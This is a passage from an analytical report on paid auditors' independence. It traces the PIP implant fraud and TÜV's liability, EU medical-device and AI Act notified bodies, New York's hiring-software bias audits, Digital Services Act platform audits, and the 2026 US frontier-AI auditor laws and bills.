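In 2009, the French health products agency received information about possible problems. Its inspectors went to the factory on 16 and 17 March 2010 and found that many implants contained a gel other than Nusil's. PIP was in liquidation two weeks later, and its founder, Jean-Claude Mas, was eventually sentenced to four years in prison. The inspection was much like the back-checks in Gujarat but came more than seven years after the fraud began.

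PIP sold nearly a million defective implants between 2001 and 2010, according to Le Quotidien du Médecin. About 30,000 women in France had them, and more than 18,000 had had them removed by 2018. An earlier report in the same newspaper put the number of women with PIP implants worldwide at 300,000, with over 7,500 ruptures reported to the French agency. These totals are rough because many countries kept no proper register of who received which implant. A British report in 2012 found that PIP implants ruptured twice as often as others, according to DW's *PIP breast implants*.

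### What TÜV had to inspect

With PIP bankrupt, thousands of women sued TÜV. One was Elisabeth Schmitt, who had received PIP implants in Germany in 2008 and later had them removed. She claimed €40,000 and argued that TÜV would have discovered the fraud if it had looked at PIP's delivery notes and invoices. The German courts asked the EU's highest court what the 1993 directive required.

In *Elisabeth Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland LGA Products GmbH* (2017), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that a notified body had no general duty to make unannounced visits, examine devices or read the manufacturer's business records. If it had evidence that a device might break the rules, however, it had to take all the steps necessary to meet its obligations. The court also held that the purpose of notified bodies' work is to protect patients, but it left the conditions for compensation to national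 law.

The weakness of this rule is that it requires certifiers to act on warning signs but not to look for them. Verbruggen and van Leeuwen doubt that announced visits alone would ever uncover a fraud like PIP's. A notified body that examined very little would rarely have evidence that obliged it to examine more.

Schmitt lost in June 2017, when Germany's highest civil court found that TÜV had not breached its duties, because she had not shown that it knew or should have known of the fraud before her operation. A lower court had added that PIP was cunning enough to deceive the French authorities as well. This is a fair reason not to assume that public inspectors would have done better.

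French judges eventually reached the opposite conclusion, mainly because they had different facts. The criminal investigation showed that PIP's purchases of Nusil gel fell sharply from 2002. In 2004 PIP bought none at all, yet it made about 20,000 of the implants that were supposed to contain it. PIP deleted its purchases of the unapproved gel from its computer records but did not invent purchases of the approved one, so the shortfall was there to see. (Verbruggen and van Leeuwen write that PIP did falsify invoices to hide it. The Cour de cassation's version rests on the investigation and is probably the better guide.)

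TÜV's auditors had checked PIP's purchasing department on visits between November 2004 and February 2009. The Cour de cassation agreed with the appeal court that a year in which PIP bought no approved gel was an obvious anomaly and justified a surprise visit. The courts reasoned that such a visit would have exposed the fraud, because PIP's staff hid the unapproved gel only when they knew auditors were coming. Asking Nusil, the supplier of the approved gel, about its deliveries would have been enough to confirm the suspicion.

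TÜV replied that the comparison was harder than it sounded, because an auditor would have had to pick out one gel among the many materials PIP ordered, then allow for stocks and cancelled orders. TÜV also said it had no reason to try, since PIP's implants ruptured no more often than other makers' until late 2009. AFP's *German certifier in breast implant scandal set for retrial* (2018) reported that TÜV had called the fraud "undetectable" after an earlier defeat. Stocks might explain a small discrepancy, but they could hardly explain a year in which PIP made implants without buying any of the gel.

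The French rulings concern negligence. The courts did not find that TÜV knew of the fraud or passed PIP to keep a client, so the case is weak evidence of auditor capture in the strict sense. It is better evidence for the milder claim that a certifier competing for contracts had little reason to offer more surprise visits and laboratory tests than the law required, because they cost money and annoy the client.

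### The French liability cases

In the first group action, a commercial court in Toulon held TÜV liable to about 1,600 women in November 2013 and ordered interim payments of roughly €3,000 each. An appeal court in Aix-en-Provence reversed this in 2015. The Cour de cassation annulled the reversal in 2018 and sent the case to Paris, according to Cour d'appel de Paris (2021). The Paris judges found TÜV liable in May 2021, but only for the period from September 2006 to April 2010, which left several hundred women without compensation, as Le Quotidien du Médecin's *Prothèses mammaires PIP* reported.

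A second action involved more than 20,000 women from 14 countries. The Toulon court awarded them €60 million in interim payments in January 2017. In February 2021 the Aix court held TÜV liable, after siding with it six years earlier. Cour d'appel d'Aix-en-Provence (2021) described this as the first appeal court decision to hold TÜV liable. More than 13,000 women were to receive €3,000 each, and the court rejected over 6,200 claims for lack of evidence.

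In May 2023 the Cour de cassation upheld the finding of fault but annulled the award. The Aix judges had made TÜV pay for implants sold since April 2001, although the fraud began in late 2002 and the judges themselves had found that the auditors should have noticed it in November 2004. The Cour de cassation sent the question of damages to an appeal court in Lyon. According to Bandon-Tourret and Clarac (2025) in *Product Liability and Safety 2025*, two further rulings in 2024 confirmed that a certifier can be liable for failing to make unannounced inspections.

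The first final awards came on 29 January 2026. The Toulon court ordered TÜV to pay 371 women, 341 of them British, between €6,000 and €47,000 each, the news agency EFE reported. The women's lawyer expected similar decisions over the following two years.

So certifiers can now expect to pay patients for careless work, at least in France. The delay makes the deterrent much weaker. In the repeat-business example, the auditor values money received a year from now at 0.9 of money today. At that rate, a euro paid in January 2026 was worth about 11 cents to TÜV in November 2004 (0.9²¹). Notified bodies must also carry liability insurance, which spreads the cost further.

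### A fictitious hip implant

While the PIP cases were starting, journalists from the *BMJ* and the *Daily Telegraph* tested how certifiers treated a prospective client. They invented a metal-on-metal hip implant based on a device that its maker had recalled worldwide for safety reasons. They presented it to 14 notified bodies in five countries and asked for quotations, according to Medical Xpress' *BMJ and Daily Telegraph's fake hip exposes failing European device regulation* (2012). The EU had 78 notified bodies for medical devices at the time.

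*Manufacturers offered helping hand with EU approval* (Cohen, 2012) describes how reporters posing as staff of a Chinese manufacturer visited an office in Seoul, where they discussed certification for the European market. The journalists concluded that some notified bodies cared more about winning business than about protecting patients.

An unscrupulous manufacturer could have done what the reporters did. A certificate from any notified body opened the whole EU market, so a company needed to find only one lenient certifier among 78, and it could look in whichever country supervised certifiers least. However, the journalists did not choose the 14 certifiers they approached at random, and a friendly sales meeting does not prove that a certifier would have approved an unsafe device. Their investigation shows that auditor shopping was easy, but it does not show how many unsafe devices reached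 patients because of it.

### Stricter designation and surprise visits

The Commission proposed a new law in 2012, but the first changes were made before it passed. From 2013, experts from the Commission and from other member states joined national authorities in assessing notified bodies. These joint assessments address a conflict of interest between countries, since a state that designates a lax certifier gains jobs and fees while most of the patients at risk may live elsewhere. The Commission also recommended unannounced visits to manufacturers in 2013.

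The Medical Device Regulation of 2017 made both practices binding and added to them. Existing notified bodies had to apply for designation again under tougher requirements. They must visit each maker of higher-risk devices unannounced at least once every five years and test a sample of its products. For the riskiest class, auditors must also check that the quantity of materials bought matches the number of finished devices.

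These rules address the failures in the PIP case almost point by point. The fraud lasted about seven and a half years, so the minimum of one surprise visit every five years would have required at least one visit during it, though a shorter fraud could still fall between visits. If half of the implants on the production line had contained industrial gel, testing five at random would have missed the gel only about 3 per cent of the time (0.5⁵).

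The Regulation also makes it harder for manufacturers to shop around for a notified body. A manufacturer can't apply to two at once for the same assessment, and it has to disclose any earlier application that it withdrew before a decision or that another body refused. A lead auditor should normally not audit the same manufacturer for more than three years in a row. For some high-risk implants, a panel of independent experts reviews the notified body's assessment of the clinical evidence. But manufacturers still choose and pay their notified body, and they can switch to another.

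### Too few certifiers

The number of notified bodies fell from 78 in 2012 to about 20 when the Regulation took effect in May 2021, partly because designation became tougher. It had recovered to roughly 50 by 2025. Some of the missing firms had merged, stopped certifying devices or lost their status when Britain left the EU, and others were waiting for approval. Those that remained had to reassess devices already on sale as well as assess new ones.

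Manufacturers could not get certificates under the stricter rules before their old ones ran out, so the EU repeatedly postponed the deadlines. A&O Shearman's *Medical devices* attributes the extensions to the notified bodies' lack of capacity. A 2023 amendment allowed many devices approved under the old rules to stay on the market until the end of 2027 or 2028, depending on their risk.

One advantage of having few certifiers is that a manufacturer can't easily threaten to leave if it would have to queue for another. This shrinks the renewal gap in the repeat-business model. New York's garages passed more cars when they had more rivals nearby, so certifiers with few rivals should approve fewer devices. But a regulator will hesitate to strike off a poor certifier if hundreds of manufacturers depend on it, much as governments would find it hard to close one of the Big Four audit firms.

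In December 2025 the Commission proposed to simplify the rules. Its evaluation had found unnecessary costs, administrative bottlenecks and delays in patients' access to devices (Amand-Eeckhout, 2026). Certificates would no longer expire after five years, and notified bodies would instead carry out periodic reviews based on risk (Morgan Lewis, *European Commission Issues Proposal to Simplify Medical Devices Regulations*, 2025). Manufacturers would also have more flexibility in the clinical evidence they use.

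Replacing fixed renewals with risk-based reviews could free staff for the devices that most need attention. It would also give more discretion to certifiers whose clients prefer light reviews, so the change depends on closer supervision of the certifiers. According to the European Parliament's summary, the proposal includes extra EU resources for that supervision. But a 2023 law had already loosened it by moving notified bodies' first full reassessment from three years to five. Medtech Insight's *European Commission Proposal To Free Up Notified Body Time* described this change when the Commission proposed it.

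A few days before the main proposal, the Commission had also published draft rules on how notified bodies should run their assessments. In March 2026, Simmons & Simmons' *EU proposes overhaul of MDR & IVDR* (2026) gave summer 2026 as the expected time for adoption, which is quick for changes that both Parliament and national governments must agree to.

### Notified bodies under the AI Act

The EU's AI Act of 2024 also uses notified bodies for some of the AI systems it classes as high-risk. If AI is part of a product that already needs a notified body, such as a lift or a medical device, the same body also checks that the AI complies with the Act.

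Most other high-risk systems are not assessed by an outside certifier. Developers of software that screens job applicants or decides who gets a loan assess their own systems, which amounts to a first-party audit. The main exception is biometric identification. Developers of these systems need a notified body unless they have fully applied official European standards or common specifications, in which case they can choose to do the assessment themselves.

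The independence duties resemble those for medical devices. A notified body must be independent of the developer, its competitors and anyone else with an economic interest in the system. Neither the body nor its staff may help design, market or use the systems it assesses, and the body may not sell consultancy that could compromise its judgment. The Act still allows the developer to pay the body and to choose any notified body on the list.

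The EU's AI Act lets developers choose the notified body that assesses their system, with one exception. When police, immigration or asylum authorities are going to use a biometric system that needs outside assessment, a public supervisory authority takes the place of the notified body. EU legislators evidently thought a certifier chosen by the developer was not good enough for these systems, though secrecy was probably also a reason.

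States have been able to designate notified bodies under the AI Act since August 2025, but the duties these bodies will check start later. An amendment in force since 27 July 2026 postponed those duties to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, such as biometric identification, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The Commission's proposal of December 2025 would exempt medical devices from most of the AI Act's requirements and leave AI in medicine mainly to the device rules, according to Gleiss Lutz's *Radical simplification of the MDR and IVDR*.

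## Audits of hiring software in New York City and of large online platforms in the European Union

Since July 2023, New York City has required employers who use hiring software to get an outside audit of it. The EU's AI Act lets most developers of hiring software assess their own systems, but a separate EU law, the Digital Services Act, requires yearly outside audits of the largest online platforms. Under both the New York law and the Digital Services Act, companies choose and pay their own auditors, who have few settled standards to work from.

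### The bias audit in New York

New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021, Automated Employment Decision Tools* covers software that scores, ranks or sorts job applicants or employees up for promotion. An employer may use such a tool only if an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year and the employer has put a summary of the results on its website. The employer must also tell applicants who live in the city about the tool at least ten business days before using it.

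The auditor works out how often the tool selects people of each sex, each racial or ethnic group, and each combination of the two. The main figure in the audit is the impact ratio:

impact ratio = selection rate of a group / selection rate of the most selected group

*Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) gives an example. If 100 men and 100 women apply and the tool advances 50 men and 40 women, the impact ratio for women is 0.40 / 0.50, or 0.8. American regulators often treat a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of discrimination, a rule of thumb known as the four-fifths rule. But Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.5 and keep using the tool. Rejected applicants can still sue under other laws.

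When a tool scores applicants instead of selecting them, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median. This can miss a large disparity if the employer interviews only the top scorers. For example, if 50 of 100 men and 50 of 100 women score above the median, the ratio of the women's rate to the men's is 1. But if the employer interviews only the 20 highest scorers, and they are 16 men and four women, the ratio for interviews is 0.25.

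A single selection can change a small group's ratio substantially. The city's rules include a sample audit of about 2,600 applicants, in which only one ratio falls below 0.8. That ratio is for 17 Native American women, of whom the tool selected seven. One more selection would have raised their ratio from 0.79 to 0.90. The auditor could also have omitted the ratio, because the rules allow this for any group that makes up less than 2 per cent of the data.

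### Who may audit, and who needs an audit

New York City's rules define an independent auditor as someone capable of objective and impartial judgment. They exclude anyone who has helped to use, develop or distribute the hiring software, and anyone who, during the audit, is employed by or has a significant financial interest in the employer or the software vendor.

The definition does not address the auditor's incentive to win repeat business. The employer or vendor can hire the same auditor every year, and an auditor can take a job with the client as soon as the audit is over. There is also no list of approved auditors, which is unusual when the auditee selects and pays the auditor.

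Employers also decide for themselves whether they need an audit, and they do not have to explain that decision to the city. Under the final rules, the law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. An employer that gives equal weight to a software score and a recruiter's score therefore falls outside the law. The original proposal would have covered most hiring tools, according to PYMNTS's *Cornell University Finds Few Companies Disclosing AI Influence on Hiring*.

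Wright and colleagues searched for the required documents soon after the law took effect. According to Gerchick and colleagues, that 2024 study found only 13 different audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. Wright and colleagues called the result "null compliance" because an outsider cannot tell whether an employer that has published no audit is breaking the law, has decided that the law does not cover its tool, or uses no such tool.

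Gerchick and colleagues, two of whom work for the American Civil Liberties Union, searched for longer and found 44 reports by November 2024. These contained 116 audits, each covering one tool and one type of job. Only about 2 per cent of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue, had published an audit, although more than 98 per cent used software to track applicants, according to an industry report. Much of that software may not meet the law's definition, and some of the companies may not hire in New York, so the gap does not measure lawbreaking. But employers can exempt themselves from the rule, and those with the worst results have the most reason to do so.

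### What the published audits contain

Gerchick and colleagues found at least one impact ratio below 0.8 in 53 per cent of the audits they collected. Wright and colleagues had found that 96 per cent of individual ratios were above 0.8. The findings are compatible because an audit reports many ratios. The 13 early reports had about 30 each, and if each ratio independently had a 4 per cent chance of being below 0.8, about 71 per cent of reports would contain at least one below that threshold (1 − 0.96³⁰).

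These auditors therefore reported at least some unwelcome figures. They had less reason to hide them than most hired auditors do, since a low ratio carries no automatic penalty. But the figures are often weak evidence of how a tool treats applicants.

Many applicants do not state their sex or race, and 83 per cent of the audits reported missing information of this kind. Gerchick and colleagues calculated how much it could matter. If x applicants are of unknown background, the true selection rate of a group lies between two limits:

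selected / (applied + x) ≤ selection rate ≤ (selected + x) / (applied + x)

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a tool selects 45 of 100 women and half of the men, and that another 50 applicants did not state their sex. The reported ratio for women is 0.9. If all 50 were women, the true ratio could be from 0.6 to 1.27, depending on how many of them the tool selected. On this extreme assumption, 70 per cent of the ratios in the sample could have been below 0.8. On the more realistic assumption that the missing applicants resemble the others, the share falls to 28 per cent.

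Some audits used no data from real applicants. The law allows invented "test data" when there are too few real cases, and 16 per cent of the reports relied on it. In at least one audit, the auditor generated the applicants' scores with a random number generator. Random scores will give every large group a ratio close to 1, regardless of how the tool treats real people.

Three-quarters of the reports used records of real applicants, but often not the employer's own. An auditor may pool data from many employers that use the same tool, even if they set different cut-off scores. Several large companies published audits of HireVue's interview software with many identical results, probably because the results came from the same analysis. An applicant reading one of these audits could not tell how much of it described the company that published it.

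The market for these audits is small. Gerchick and colleagues identified 11 auditors, and three of them (Holistic AI, DCI Consulting Group and BABL AI) produced 56 per cent of the reports. The researchers found 2024 follow-ups to 13 of the 25 reports from 2023, and almost all of these came from the same auditor as the year before. Employers may have found it easier to keep an auditor that knew the tool. The sample cannot show whether employers would have replaced an auditor that reported worse ratios.

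One auditor did state whether each tool had "passed" its tests. Gerchick and colleagues found no published audit in which this auditor failed a tool. The auditor may have been lenient, or its clients may have abandoned the tools that failed and never published the results.

### Enforcement by the city

An employer that uses an unaudited tool can be fined up to $500 for the first violation and between $500 and $1,500 for each later one. Each day of use counts as a separate violation, so fines for a full year of daily use could reach $546,500. The Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law, has relied mainly on complaints, but an applicant who never receives a notice may not know that software was involved and so would not know to complain.

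The New York State Comptroller reviewed the department's work from July 2023 to June 2025 and called its enforcement "ineffective". DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that three-quarters of the Comptroller's test calls to the city's complaint line never reached the department. The department had found one problem when it checked the published audits of 32 companies, while the Comptroller's staff checked the same companies and found at least 17 possible violations, some concerning the auditor's independence.

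This second review was much like a back-check, except that it examined paperwork instead of retesting the software. All 32 companies had already published an audit, so the review left out the employers most likely to be breaking the law.

If a complaint has a one-in-four chance of reaching the department, and the department notices one violation in 17, the chance of a fine even after someone complains is about 1.5 per cent. The expected cost of a year's violations is around $8,000. This is a rough estimate, since the 17 findings were potential violations and officials might look harder at a specific complaint, but it suggests that the daily fines had little deterrent effect in those years.

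The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread violations and lacked the resources to do more. It accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part, according to Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. It promised to handle complaints properly, consult the city's technology office and ask employers to demonstrate their tools. But it declined to look systematically for violations that nobody had complained about, or to investigate fully those the Comptroller had found. (Timko and Schmidt write for DCI, one of the three busiest auditors, which stands to gain business from stricter enforcement.)

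The department has since gained staff and a more aggressive commissioner, Sam Levine, who previously ran consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission. In September 2026 he announced a research division of 36 data scientists, technologists and economists to help build cases, according to WilmerHale's *Don't Try This In New York City* (2026). That autumn the department also warned companies about harmful uses of algorithms, and in October it proposed a rule to stop them from blaming their technology for violations. An earlier $131.5 million settlement with the delivery company DoorDash shows that the department will pursue large cases, but it concerned delivery workers' pay. More data scientists will help enforce Local Law 144 only if the department also starts looking for employers that have published nothing.

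### Platform audits under the Digital Services Act

Article 37 of the Digital Services Act requires very large online platforms and search engines to pay for an independent audit at least once a year. These are services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. The European Commission decides which services qualify. A platform can challenge that decision in court, but it cannot exempt itself as a New York employer can.

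The auditor of a large online platform in the European Union checks whether the platform handles reports of illegal content properly, assesses the risks its service creates, explains its recommendation systems and keeps a public archive of advertisements, among other duties. The auditor then gives an opinion that is positive, positive with comments, or negative. Unless the opinion is positive without comments, the auditor must recommend changes, and the platform has a month to explain how it will make them or justify doing something else. The platform must also publish the audit report, but may remove confidential information.

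Article 37 limits the auditor's ties to the platform in three ways:

- The auditor may not sell the platform non-audit services related to the matters under audit, from 12 months before the audit begins until 12 months after it ends.
- It may not audit the same platform under the article for more than ten consecutive years.
- Its fee may not depend on the result.

The limit on non-audit services resembles the one in American financial auditing but allows unrelated consulting. The ten-year limit, like similar limits for financial auditors, does little in the early years. The ban on contingent fees stops a platform from offering a bonus for a positive opinion, but the platform can still choose not to rehire the auditor after a negative one.

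| | New York City | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides whether the law applies | The employer, unless the city investigates | The European Commission |
| Who selects and pays the auditor | The employer or software vendor | The platform |
| What the auditor reports | Ratios by sex and race, with no pass mark | An opinion on the platform's compliance with many duties |
| Limit on years with one client | None | Ten in a row |
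| Maximum fine for the company | $1,500 a day per violation | 6 per cent of yearly worldwide turnover |

### Auditing without settled standards

New York's rules give a formula for the impact ratio, but auditors applied it differently. By definition no ratio can exceed 1, yet 54 per cent of the audits that Gerchick and colleagues studied contained at least one that did, usually because auditors disagreed about which groups to use for comparison. Cen and Alur's *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that the rules also let the auditor decide how to examine the software, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. An auditor who wants to please a client can make each of these choices in the client's favour without breaking a rule.

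The European audits cover broader duties, which are harder to measure. The Digital Services Act requires platforms to deal with reports of illegal content in a "timely" way and to take "reasonable, proportionate and effective" measures against serious risks, but it sets no numerical thresholds for these terms. Auditors have therefore relied heavily on benchmarks that the platforms set. A platform that takes two days to deal with most reports would fail against its own target of 24 hours but pass against a target of 72 hours, so a demanding target makes a bad opinion more likely. An auditor can reject a target as too weak, but it has little to support its objection without an agreed standard.

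Large accounting firms have done much of this auditing. They have the staff and long experience testing whether companies follow their own procedures, but that experience is less useful for judging, for instance, whether a recommendation system harms teenagers. These firms also sell many other services to large companies, so a platform's business may be worth far more to them than the fee for one audit.

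In *AI Auditing*, Farley and Lansang (2025) argue for compulsory audits, modeled on financial auditing, by professional auditors who follow set standards under government oversight. Common standards would make audits easier to compare and poor ones easier to identify. The results would still need to be checked, as EY's audits of Wirecard showed.

Some auditors paid by platforms have issued negative opinions under the Digital Services Act, which is good evidence that paying for an audit does not guarantee a pass. These auditors may have feared for their reputations, or expected the Commission to investigate the same duties. A negative opinion also leads first to an improvement plan and not automatically to a fine, so the platform has less reason to replace the auditor. A better test of independence would be whether auditors that give negative opinions lose the contract more often than others,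 and whether the Commission's investigations find serious violations that the auditors missed.

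## Licensed auditors for frontier AI developers: the new American laws and bills

Frontier developers are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. In 2026, Illinois passed a law that requires the largest of them to hire an auditor every year, California began to regulate who may audit AI, and members of Congress introduced a bill to create federal licences for auditors. Under all of these measures, the developer chooses its own auditor.

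### Regulatory markets

Much of this legislation draws on the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield's idea of "regulatory markets". The government sets a required outcome, such as a limit on the risk that a model helps someone build a biological weapon. It licenses private bodies to check that developers achieve this outcome, and each body works out its own tests and detailed standards. Developers must buy oversight from one of these bodies, which compete for their business. If a body fails to hold its clients to the required outcome, the government can revoke its licence.

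According to Scholl's *Don’t let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety*, Hadfield described a version for AI in 2023 with Jack Clark of Anthropic, itself a frontier developer. The policy writer Dean Ball proposed a similar system, which he compared to bank supervision. Fathom, a non-profit, turned Ball's version into model legislation, according to *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, an essay from the Institute for Law and AI (LawAI). Fathom says that philanthropists fund it and that it takes no money from corporations. The private bodies are now usually called independent verification organizations (IVOs).

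Supporters argue that officials understand frontier models less well than the companies building them, and that rules written in advance soon go out of date. An IVO can hire specialists and change its tests as the technology changes, which are real advantages over a fixed rulebook. But an IVO largely writes the standard it applies, while ordinary auditors apply one written by others, so a developer that picks its IVO also picks the standard.

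Fathom's version makes the IVO weaker than it is in Hadfield and Clark's. Developers join voluntarily, in return for partial protection from lawsuits. Scholl points out that Fathom's version also gives the IVO no power to impose penalties short of ending the relationship. An IVO that could only withdraw its certificate would have to give up a client's fees to punish the client.

### Compulsory audits in Illinois

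Governor JB Pritzker signed the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* in July 2026. It was the first state law to require independent audits of frontier developers, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). The act's audit rules apply to developers that had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year and trained a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations.

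From 1 January 2028, each of these companies must publish a safety framework that describes how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks. The Act defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in one incident. The incident must also be of a kind the Act lists, such as a model giving expert help with a chemical weapon or evading its developer's control.

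The developer must also hire a third party every year to audit its compliance. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the result. The auditor must be competent, which includes having employed or contracted specialists in the safety of frontier models. The auditor reports whether the developer has substantially complied, describes any material deviations and assesses the developer's internal controls.

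The main weakness is that the developer writes the framework it is audited against. The Act lists ten topics that the framework must cover but does not specify how safe a model has to be. A developer that promises a month of testing and tests for a week breaks its framework, but the same week of testing would probably comply if it had promised only "appropriate" testing. Developers therefore have a reason to set themselves easy targets, as do large online platforms in the EU.

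The Act does not create a list of approved auditors from which Illinois could remove a lenient one. The audit rules also do not limit how long an auditor can serve or prevent a developer from replacing one that reported violations.

The auditor delivers its report to the developer, which has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy. The state's emergency management agency and attorney general also receive the redacted copy, and the developer can keep its redactions even when officials ask to see the report. The developer may forbid the auditor to take notes or keep copies, to protect its secrets. Some secrecy is reasonable, since a leak could help someone steal a model, but anyone who later wants to check the auditor's work may have few records to examine.

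Only the attorney general can enforce the Act. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). Even for the smallest company covered, $3 million is 0.6 per cent of a year's revenue.

Capitol News Illinois reported that concerns from Anthropic and others led to amendments on auditors' qualifications and the contents of the audit. Developers know a good deal about what an auditor would need to understand, but this also meant that Anthropic helped decide who would be qualified to audit it.

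### Optional audits in California and Connecticut's pilot

California regulates AI auditors but does not require any developer to hire one. Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws on 9 September 2026. The first, summarised in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), creates a public register of these auditors. From January 2029, only registered auditors may sell or carry out audits of the controls that an AI system needs to comply with state law. Anyone can report misconduct by a registered auditor, and the state's Government Operations Agency can investigate, remove the auditor from the register and refer the case to the attorney general.

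Registered auditors may not take on a client if a financial, business or employment tie would reasonably be expected to impair their independence. They also may not review their own earlier work, according to a law firm's account on Mondaq. An early version of the bill barred auditors from working for a client for 12 months after an audit, but the final law only bars them from seeking or accepting a job there while they are taking part in the audit. Accountants in good standing with the state's accountancy board are exempt from some of the independence rules.

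The second law lets auditors apply for voluntary designation as an independent verification organization (IVO). *SB 813* (CalMatters, 2026) requires the agency to consider an applicant's expertise, methods and freedom from client control. An IVO may charge market rates, but its fee may not depend on the result. The agency must also write procedures for suspending or ending a designation, which must take into account factors including conflicts of interest, misleading reports and cybersecurity lapses.

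Some commentary on SB 813 describes outdated versions of the bill. An early version gave developers a defence against certain lawsuits if a designated private body had certified their model. Legislators later replaced this with a presumption that the developer had taken reasonable care, which the person suing could try to rebut, and then removed the presumption as well. Under the final law, an audit that follows one of the agency's standards is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit over harm. The bill passed without the liability shield, although LawAI's essay states that it failed. Fathom proposed the bill and was still listed as its source in January 2026, according to the California Senate Rules Committee's *SB 813* (2026).

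Removing the legal protection that came with certification probably made auditor shopping less attractive. If any certificate protects a developer in court, the developer has an incentive to buy the one that is easiest to get. A court that weighs an audit as evidence can give more weight to a careful auditor's report. But developers now have less reason to pay for an audit.

On 18 September Newsom signed Executive Order N-9-26, which brought some of the deadlines forward. The agency must publish its criteria for IVOs by 1 May 2027. (Mondaq's account gives both 1 May and 1 December 2027 as the deadline for opening the register.)

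The order also gave the agency until 16 November 2026 to send the governor's office recommendations, developed with national experts, on four possible measures:

- stationing IVOs inside frontier companies
- having IVOs verify those companies' safety frameworks, transparency reports and risk assessments
- a "kill switch" for frontier models, verified by the government
- wider incident reporting that covers loss of control over a model

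SB 813 does not require any company to hire an IVO, so compulsory on-site verifiers would probably need a new law.

Connecticut is trying the model on a small scale. Its AI law, SB 5, has 39 sections that take effect between October 2026 and January 2028, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 5 in Five*. The legislature's analysis of the bill (Connecticut General Assembly, 2026) describes a pilot in which the state's consumer protection department may approve up to five verifiers to check compliance with state laws on AI and data privacy. LawAI says certification would help a company in court but not fully protect it.

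Connecticut's plan calls for the Institute for Municipal and Regional Policy to evaluate the pilot. The results would be much more useful if the department randomly assigned verifiers to some companies and let others choose their own, because nobody has yet compared the two methods for AI audits.

### The federal FRONTIER Act

Six members of the House of Representatives, three from each party, introduced the FRONTIER Act as H.R. 9925 on 23 July 2026. The House referred it to two committees the same day, and LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists no later action. The bill would still have to pass both chambers of Congress to become law.

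The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would require two kinds of audit. Developers with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years would need a yearly compliance audit, under rules almost identical to those in Illinois. Those with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would also have to hire a licensed IVO to judge whether their precautions are good enough and whether they follow their own frameworks.

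Under the bill, precautions are good enough if they ensure that a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, which leaves a great deal to the IVO's judgment. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model offers $20 billion in benefits and a catastrophe would cost $1 trillion. The precautions are adequate only if the chance of a catastrophe is below 2 per cent. An IVO that estimates the chance at 1 per cent would approve them, and one that estimates it at 3 per cent would not. Even if the second IVO is right, there is a 97 per cent chance that no catastrophe happens, so it would rarely become clear which estimate was better.

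The bill would give developers much less control over what an audit report says and whether it is published than they have in Illinois. The IVO would report at least every six months, sending each report to the developer and a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security at the same time. Officials could read the full report on request, and the Under Secretary could review redactions in the public version. An IVO that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to notify the Secretary of Commerce, who could order the developer to suspend work on the model.

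The fines are also heavier than in Illinois, at up to $1 million a day for each violation. A single violation lasting a year could cost a developer at the $5 billion revenue threshold over a fifth of its average yearly revenue.

The bill has no express rule on what an IVO may charge, how long it may serve or when the developer may dismiss it. The bans on result-dependent fees and shared financial interests apply only to the yearly compliance audits. The Under Secretary would have to write conflict-of-interest rules for IVOs within 180 days of the bill becoming law. These rules could close the gaps, for example by requiring official approval before a developer replaces its IVO.

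The table compares the main texts on the seven questions.

| | Illinois | California | FRONTIER Act, for IVOs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who writes the standard | The developer, on topics set by law | The state writes the law, and IVOs propose methods for assessing risk | Congress sets the outcome, and the IVO proposes tests for official approval |
| Who approves auditors | Nobody | The Government Operations Agency | The Under Secretary |
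| Who selects the auditor | The developer | The company, if it wants an audit | The developer |
| Who pays | The developer | The company | The developer |
| Who can dismiss the auditor | The developer | The company, while the agency can remove it from the register | The developer, while the Under Secretary can revoke its licence |
| Who receives the report | The developer, then the state and public in redacted form | The company | The Under Secretary and developer together, then the public in redacted form |
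| Who checks the auditor's work | The audit rules name nobody | The agency, if it suspects a violation | The Under Secretary, who can order another assessment |

The FRONTIER Act would also prevent states from imposing new obligations on developers concerning outside audits of catastrophic risk. This would probably override the audit requirement in Illinois. California's rules might survive, since most apply to auditors rather than developers.

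### Revoking a licence

Hadfield's proposal relies on the threat of revocation to keep IVOs strict even though developers pay them. The FRONTIER Act would require the Under Secretary to revoke an IVO's licence after finding that models it had verified lacked acceptable precautions. The IVO could keep its licence by showing that it had reported the weakness and recommended an adequate remedy, and that the developer had failed to act. This exception gives IVOs a good reason to report problems, but it may also encourage them to recommend unnecessary changes to protect themselves.

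The threat of revocation is stronger when an IVO has more income to lose. In the repeat-business example, a false pass saves the auditor 112 and each client is worth 276. An IVO with two such clients would lose about 552 along with its licence, so honesty pays only if the risk of revocation for a false pass is above 20 per cent. With six clients, the threshold is about 7 per cent. Only a handful of companies are likely to be large enough to need an IVO, so if several IVOs compete, each may have only one or two clients and relatively little to lose. A large accounting firm would have other business to protect, though it might also sell other services to the same developers.

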